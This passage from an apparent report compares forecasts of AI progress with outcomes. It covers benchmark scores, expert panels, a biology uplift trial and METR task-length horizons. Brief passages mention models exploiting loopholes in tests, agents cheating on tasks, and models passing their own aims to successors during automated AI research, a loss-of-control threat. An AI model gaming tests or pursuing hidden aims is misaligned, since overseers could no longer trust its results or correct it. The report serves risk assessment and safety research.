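| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | none | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | none | none | 40% | 40.7% |

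Both methods greatly underestimated how quickly scores would rise on Cybench, the test closest to a systemic risk. Epoch AI read some respondents' reasons and found that many had discussed the test's difficulty without extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

On RE-Bench, human forecasters did far better than the fitted curve. Pimpale and colleagues' central estimate for reaching expert level was December 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level by the end of 2025, at least on the five of the seven tasks that evaluators ran. The result fell within the researchers' 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which rules out very little. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the curve's RE-Bench forecast was based on scores from tests in which evaluators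 had made little effort to get the best out of the models. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative for this reason, and because most of their data predated reasoning models.

SWE-bench Verified seems to be the exception, since both methods overestimated the score. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that problems and solutions had leaked into models' training data, and recommended a different test. OpenAI had also examined the roughly 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected answers, might have scored only about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed problems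 lower, at 5 to 10%. If OpenAI's figures are right, the forecasts of 87% and 88% may have been too high more because of flaws in the test than because they overestimated the models.

### Forecasting the risk level itself

The AI Digest also asked a question much closer to what the Code requires. Under its 2023 safety policy, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The median forecast for a rise from low to medium was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the median forecast for a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three ratings rose.

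These three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to rank anyone, but the same people forecast test scores much more accurately. According to Epoch AI, the biggest mistake was about biology. Many respondents reasonably doubted that models would help design truly new threats, but OpenAI's definition also covered models that gave people with basic training meaningful help with known threats. Experts also expected AI to progress more slowly on a virology test than it did.

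The fourth area was persuasion, where the median forecast gave a 40% chance that the risk rating would rise from medium to high. Nobody could score this forecast because OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy in April 2025. Forecasting a company's own risk rating partly means predicting what the company will decide to measure and report.

### A longer record

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a view over several years. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biology and climate, who answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved:

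| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four outcomes. This makes the four misses weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they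 did.

Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The more accurate forecasters did not have distinctive views about the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so a good record of forecasting next year's scores is little help in deciding whom to believe about long-term risk.

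The same institute has since started a panel that answers new questions in regular waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it that November. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Few on the panel can have expected this so soon, though it doesn't prove the 60% wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits giving a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

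Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared several of the panel's forecasts with actual results. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's average, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

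A later wave had a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Todd's comparison is biased, however, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too slow well before the deadline, but nobody can know that it was too fast until the deadline has passed. Any count made in October will therefore find mostly forecasts that were too slow. The panel also disagreed widely, which its medians don't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems were low, but a quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at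 least 60% by 2030.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Forecasters underestimated progress partly because it sped up and they were slow to accept it. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued and those forecasts were too low.

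Another part is arithmetic, because scores near the bottom of an S-curve grow by multiplication. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, which Todd admits to overlooking. If models score 5% on a test one year and 19% the next, a forecaster who adds another 14 points each year will predict 33% and then 47%. If the scores follow an S-curve and progress is steady, they will be 51% and then 82%.

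The same arithmetic shows how much forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench. The natural unit on an S-curve is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. The median forecast was a rise from 35% to 62%, a gain of 1.1 units. The score actually rose to 82%, a gain of 2.1 units, so progress was almost twice as fast as forecast. This is a more serious error than the 20-point gap suggests.

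Scores are also hard to forecast on new tests that hardly any model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that nearly all the data on such a test come from the flat part of the curve, so a curve fitted to them will probably make the test look harder than it is. Developers usually need forecasts most for these tests, because it is too late for long-range planning once models partly have a dangerous capability.

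The superforecasters' usual habits may have made their forecasts worse. Assuming that little will change works well on most questions about world affairs, and the no-change method did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who has learned over hundreds of questions to expect little change will tend to underestimate changes in a quantity that moves quickly every year.

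### Are there sudden jumps?

Forecasters could not be blamed for slow forecasts if capabilities appeared without warning. According to Pimpale and colleagues, researchers noticed in 2022 that scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, rose suddenly in more advanced models. Others called such abilities "emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers, and that progress could look smooth under a different marking scheme.

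Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on each step therefore produces a steep rise in the score on the whole task.

Ho and colleagues looked for a steadier trend by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their method, which Epoch's capability index also uses, gives every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen so that σ(α × (C − D)) comes as close as possible to the actual scores. This lets researchers compare models that have no tests in common. The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between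 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The calculation of C did not use dates, so the method did not force the line to be straight.

Scores on individual tests rise less steadily. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% in one step, a rise of 2.7 in log-odds. The score rose by only 0.8 during the rest of 2025, then by about 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. The people who predicted 40% for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right. However, the organisers had updated the survey's reference scores after o3's result, so anyone who answered late had already seen the jump and was forecasting a period of unusually slow progress.

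Sudden jumps therefore explain some misses on single tests, but not why forecasts across so many tests erred in the same direction. A faster underlying trend and forecasters' wrong arithmetic explain more of that shared error. A smooth underlying trend is only partly reassuring about risk. An attack on a company's network may fail if any one step fails, as in the ten-step task, so a steady rise in skill could still produce a rapid rise in successful attacks. A developer would get earlier warning by tracking success at each step than by waiting for the first complete success.

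### AI models as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters in general. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms and from data series such as economic statistics and share prices.

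Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with superforecasters' answers last collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a fairer test, a live contest earlier that year in which ten professional forecasters narrowly beat the leading AI systems on 99 questions. Contests about future events are also more reliable evidence than tests on past ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions several earlier claims of machine superiority because information about the outcomes may have leaked to the models.

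None of these contests was mainly about AI progress, but *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject. The researchers collected 288 ideas for changing small machine-learning programs and asked five recent models to predict how much each idea would change the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results (R² = 0.49).

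All five models also underestimated large changes. When a change was two units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. This resembles the human forecasters' mistake, but it may be reasonable, because a forecaster with incomplete knowledge should keep its predictions closer to the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have predicted only about one unit, so by that standard Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme.

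Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, gave six older models questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models were often good at identifying the method that would lead to an advance, but did no better than chance at judging whether the advance would happen. They also dated advances too late, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 late by an average of nine and a half months. Some lateness was inevitable, because Wu and colleagues only asked the models to date advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would date those too late, because advances that took longer than expected were missing from the collection.

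Neither experiment compared models with people at predicting the scores of future AI systems. A developer would need that comparison before delegating its timeline estimates to a model. The evidence so far supports using a model as one more forecaster in a group, alongside a simple trend line.

### From a score to harm

The people in the AI Digest's survey were much better at predicting test scores than at predicting revenue or public opinion. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The revenue error matters for forecasting when harm will arise, because revenue is a rough sign of how widely people use AI. Someone who predicted every test score correctly could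 still have badly underestimated that use.

Tests are also simpler than the work they represent. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench gives an agent clear feedback on a few separate problems, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model that beats experts on RE-Bench may therefore be unable to run a research project. Cybench tasks likewise come with a flaw to find and a clear sign of success, but real attackers also have to choose a target and avoid detection. Models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, according to Bengio and colleagues, which can make their scores overstate their skills.

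A test score can also understate what a model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled when someone built better software around it, and criminals can build such software after a model's release. If a developer sets a risk tier at 80% on some test, a model that scores 70% in a quick internal trial may already reach that tier when a determined user runs it.

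## Biological weapons: expert forecasts checked against tests and a laboratory trial

Researchers have gone further in biology than in any other field in linking test scores to the chance of a catastrophe and then checking some of the links. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was, and how much likelier it would be if AI models gained certain abilities. Models had one of those abilities by April 2025. In a trial in a working laboratory that summer, AI helped beginners far less than forecasters expected.

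### The forecast and its conditions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

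The experts then answered the same question under a series of assumptions about what AI might be able to do. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, mentions thirteen such scenarios. In the ones it charts, experts assumed that AI models achieve a stated test result in the first three months of 2026, then estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028. The gap between the two dates leaves time for the ability to reach someone who would misuse it.

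One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.5%, five times the original figure, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The two figures put a limit on how likely the experts can have thought the test result was. A forecaster's overall risk has to be an average over the two possible worlds:

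overall risk = (chance of the result × risk with it) + (chance of no result × risk without it)

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk with the result is 1.5%, the chance of the result by early 2026 can be at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% accounts for the entire 0.3%. If the risk without the result is 0.2%, the chance of the result is only about 8%. Group medians don't have to fit the formula exactly, but the experts clearly didn't expect AI to do this well so soon.

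A conditional forecast also does not isolate the effect of its condition. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 is imagining fast progress in general, including models that are better at planning and finding information. Some of the rise to 1.5% may be due to those other abilities.

The study's median expert also put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for the test result, although millions of people being able to make a live virus sounds much more dangerous than a high score on written questions. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of much wider abilities, or they may have had too little information to distinguish between two such similar risks.

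### The test result came years early

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. Because the experts had attached so much risk to this result, the institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test existing models. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Models had probably also met a second condition, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

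By the experts' own figures, this news should have raised their estimate for 2028 towards 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that it didn't. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists whom the same institute questioned later in 2025. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that kill fewer people but cause $1 trillion in damage.

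The panels had different members, so individual experts did not necessarily contradict themselves. Developers had also added biological safeguards to several leading models by then, which could have offset some of the danger. But when experts imagined a model that could match top virologists, they may also have pictured a more powerful model than the one that did it. If so, a developer that uses such a forecast to set a risk tier could find that experts no longer consider a model so dangerous once it reaches that tier.

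### Using the forecast to argue for a safeguard

The experts in the first study also estimated the combined effect of two countermeasures in the scenario where AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The first was to keep the most advanced models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The second was for major economies to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to where it had started.

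This gives a government something to set against the cost of the measures:

deaths avoided per year = chance of the scenario × reduction in yearly risk × deaths per epidemic

The measures would reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. An epidemic in the study kills at least 100,000 people, so in that scenario they would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If a government thinks the scenario has a 10% chance of coming true, it should expect them to save at least 85 lives a year.

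The result depends heavily on how bad an epidemic would be. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model based on past cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which GovAI equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The rise is again 0.85 percentage points, which implies that the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people. With that death toll, the two safeguards would save 12,000 lives a year in the experts' scenario, or 1,200 if the scenario has a 10% chance.

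The 0.4% forecast assumes that all the safeguards are in place, so it doesn't show which one reduces the risk most. A government that can introduce only DNA screening would need a separate forecast. The 0.4% also assumes that AI gives people an ability that no model was known to give them, and a laboratory trial was needed to test whether AI was getting close to that.

### The trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 to measure uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's success at a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the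 internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks, out of five, represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safer virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but had to work out for themselves how to reach it. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

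Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the difference means very little.

The smaller steps are more informative, because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
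|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group had its largest advantage over the other group in growing cells, where it succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, this was the only task with a statistically significant difference, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 63% of the other group. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one.

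After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but is unlikely to have tripled anyone's chances on an average task.

The trial was much worse at detecting moderate effects on the full sequence. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of the 95% interval for the main result is 2.6 times the internet group's rate. That would be a success rate of about 17%, which is 10 percentage points above the internet group's. The increase in GovAI's scenario is the same size, so the trial can't quite exclude it, although the scenario involves influenza, which is harder to make than the virus in the trial.

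The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did the stages as separate exercises. It was harder in that they could not ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Superforecasters against virologists

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks. The trial's designers had also needed a guess to decide how many participants to recruit.

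| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The panel's forecast for the internet group was reasonable. At the forecast success rate of 12%, there would be about a one in ten chance of five or fewer successes. The forecast for the AI group was badly wrong. At the forecast rate of 27%, about 21 people should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would be around one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would be less than one in 200.

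Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, despite knowing the work. The virologists' main error was to overestimate undergraduate beginners. They expected nearly a third of them to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their median forecasts imply that AI would help by a factor of 1.3, the smallest of any group in the table and close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from the pooled tasks. A regulator who wanted to know only how much AI helps might have done better to ask the virologists.

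This is weak evidence for preferring either group. There were only 17 virologists, the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, and all the forecasts concerned one trial. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, neither kind of forecaster had performed better than the other.

### Too slow on the test, too fast in the laboratory

Within a year, it was clear that forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a virology test and overestimated what beginners could do with it. The first error was about the pace of AI development, which forecasters had also underestimated on many other tests. The second was about deployment context, particularly who was using the models.

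The first surprise may have contributed to the second. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, notes in an essay for METR (2026) that o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities by the time the panel made its predictions. That result made it natural to expect the model to be an excellent laboratory tutor.

But experts wrote the questions on those tests in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI became more convinced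 that AI would have helped them. The forecasters had also overestimated how much it would help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which beginners solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. Yet the models often did better alone than the beginners who were using them. Beginners therefore missed some of the models' potential benefit even in computer-based work, and the benefit was smaller in the laboratory, where the estimated uplift was 1.4.

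The trial's success rule also made high forecasts risky. A participant had to complete all three core tasks, which meant the overall success rate could not exceed the rate for the hardest one. Only 16% of the AI group assembled the DNA, so even excellent advice from the models on growing cells could not have raised the overall rate to 27%.

Forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects that experiments test. *Forecasting Social Science* compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects and found this bias on average, although the forecasts were still a good guide to which effects would be larger. A developer could correct for the bias by lowering forecasts of practical help, but there are too few biology trials to say by how much.

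### What the forecasters did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 members of the panel learned the results and answered again. Parry and colleagues found that 26 members lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, ten of them superforecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

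That is a small change given that the result surprised most of the forecasters, but it's defensible because beginners are only one source of the risk. The question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about either.

The panel also estimated the risk under different results from a repeat of the trial. Its median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it succeeded, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. The first study's experts had given almost the same figure, 1.25%, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. This agreement suggests that expert opinion is stable, though both panels could be wrong.

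The panel's median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% for 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only five successes would give a result in that range. The forecasters had just been wrong by more than 20 percentage points, yet their new forecasts were closer together than a trial of this size could distinguish. They had seen each other's answers before the second survey, so some of this agreement may be imitation.

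### What later evidence changes

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, mainly for the DNA task. Part of that task was to choose the right materials and method, which takes no manual skill.

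Only 29 people in the AI group made their last attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 finished the task, a success rate of 41% at the practical stage. The original analysis had counted 56 people as asking for the correct materials, which put the rate at about 21% and made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and then used them.

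Many of the failures happened before any hands-on work, and wrong advice from the models contributed to them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If completion of all three core tasks had also doubled, it would have reached about 10%. That is probably too high to expect in a repeat of the trial, since the people who chose a workable approach were likely to be more able in the laboratory as well. Even so, 10% is close to what the panel expected for 2030, and better advice on the other tasks would raise it further. The forecast of 7% for 2026 models therefore looks low.

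Test scores have kept rising but have become less informative. When SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the models outscored every expert on its question-and-answer tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests no longer give researchers new information, although some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. Once every leading model outscores the experts, forecasting the next score does little to help estimate risk.

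The trial therefore remains the best evidence on practical help, but it tested models from mid-2025. Its results came out in February 2026, about six months after it ended, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR's essay. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months, each covering several models, to check whether the quick tests that developers run before each release are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of what leading biology tests cost to create. Staff with the right skills are harder to find than money, and trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run.

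He also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. For a developer planning this way, the trial's most useful result may be the 6.6% figure for people without AI, because experts had disagreed widely about it and later trials can now be compared with it.

### Can anyone check a 0.3% forecast?

If one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the first gives a 97% chance of no epidemic in ten years and the second gives 86%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which forecast is better. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic. Equally strong evidence to separate 0.3% from 0.2%, the change that the trial produced in the panel's median, would take about 3,000 years, and the risk will change many times before then.

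An epidemic would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher forecast by five to one, but people would have to agree on its cause. The panel's question counted accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, and the long argument over the origin of Covid-19 suggests that people might never agree on whether an epidemic qualified.

Individual forecasters also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In the panel's first survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those probabilities imply five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Forecasters who had predicted the trial well disagreed nearly as much, so their better record doesn't show whose estimate of the risk is right.

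Researchers can test some of the steps leading up to an epidemic. The virology test and the trial each tested one, and each showed a specific error in the forecasts. But later steps, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and how many of them would fail for reasons unrelated to biology, are almost impossible to test this way. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far existing measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

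AI forecasters can at least produce such estimates more often. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which a group of leading models estimates the probability of catastrophes, including biological ones, every week (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A sudden change in their estimates could alert people to new evidence, but the estimates would be no easier to check than human forecasts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly points out that if models replace human experts, it isn't clear what their answers should match, since groups of experts disagree.

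The estimates differ less on how much AI could multiply the risk than on how large the risk is. The first study's median rose fivefold if AI matched the virologists. GovAI's rose almost sevenfold in its scenario, and the second panel's rose about fourfold if half of the trial's participants succeeded. The forecasters had read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. A government could still use the multiples to decide which AI abilities to watch for, while treating the 0.3% as little more than a guess.

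## Automated AI research: extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how much a model can do with little human help, whereas forecasts of biological risk depend on how much it can help people. Forecasters can extrapolate from several years of measurements of this autonomy.

An AI that can do AI research could help build a version of itself that is even better at research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this compresses many years of progress into months. Developers would then have only months to test each new AI model and build safeguards for it. They would also depend on AI to write and check much of the work, so people would understand less of it. A model with aims of its own might pass those aims on to its successors. Safety researchers therefore treat automated AI research as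 an early threshold for loss of control.

Developers tend to define the threshold for automated AI research by the pace of progress. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 reserved its highest level for fully automated AI research. One sign would be that, for several months, the step from one generation of models to the next took a fifth as long as in 2024. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. A company can confirm that it has passed such a threshold only after its research has sped up. Forecasters need an earlier measure, and many have used the length of the tasks that models can complete.

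### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task.
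2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits an S-curve that describes how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.
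5. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear test of success.

In a March 2026 analysis, a researcher at METR gives the curve as

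success rate = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As in the forecasts of test scores, σ is the S-curve. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take a person that long. If β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, so it may be fairly dependable only on tasks up to about that length.

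Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a time horizon is not how long a model can work by itself. It also isn't a sharp limit. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a doubling time to a date

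If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until models reach a given task length is

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The horizon must double log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times, which takes about 24 months if the doubling time is seven months and about 14 months if it is four. Forecasters can use the same formula for other skills, such as hacking, if they have the measurements.

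The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025), which covered the six years to March 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

Much of the drop in the estimated doubling time from seven months to four is due to how METR calculated it. Over the whole period since 2019, the new estimate is still 196 days. Starting in 2023 reduces it to 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. About half of the drop therefore comes from the later starting year and half from the different tasks, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. The new tasks made old models look worse and recent ones better, which steepened the trend line.

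A later starting year is reasonable if progress did speed up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster around October 2024, and that the top score on Epoch's capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction from March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

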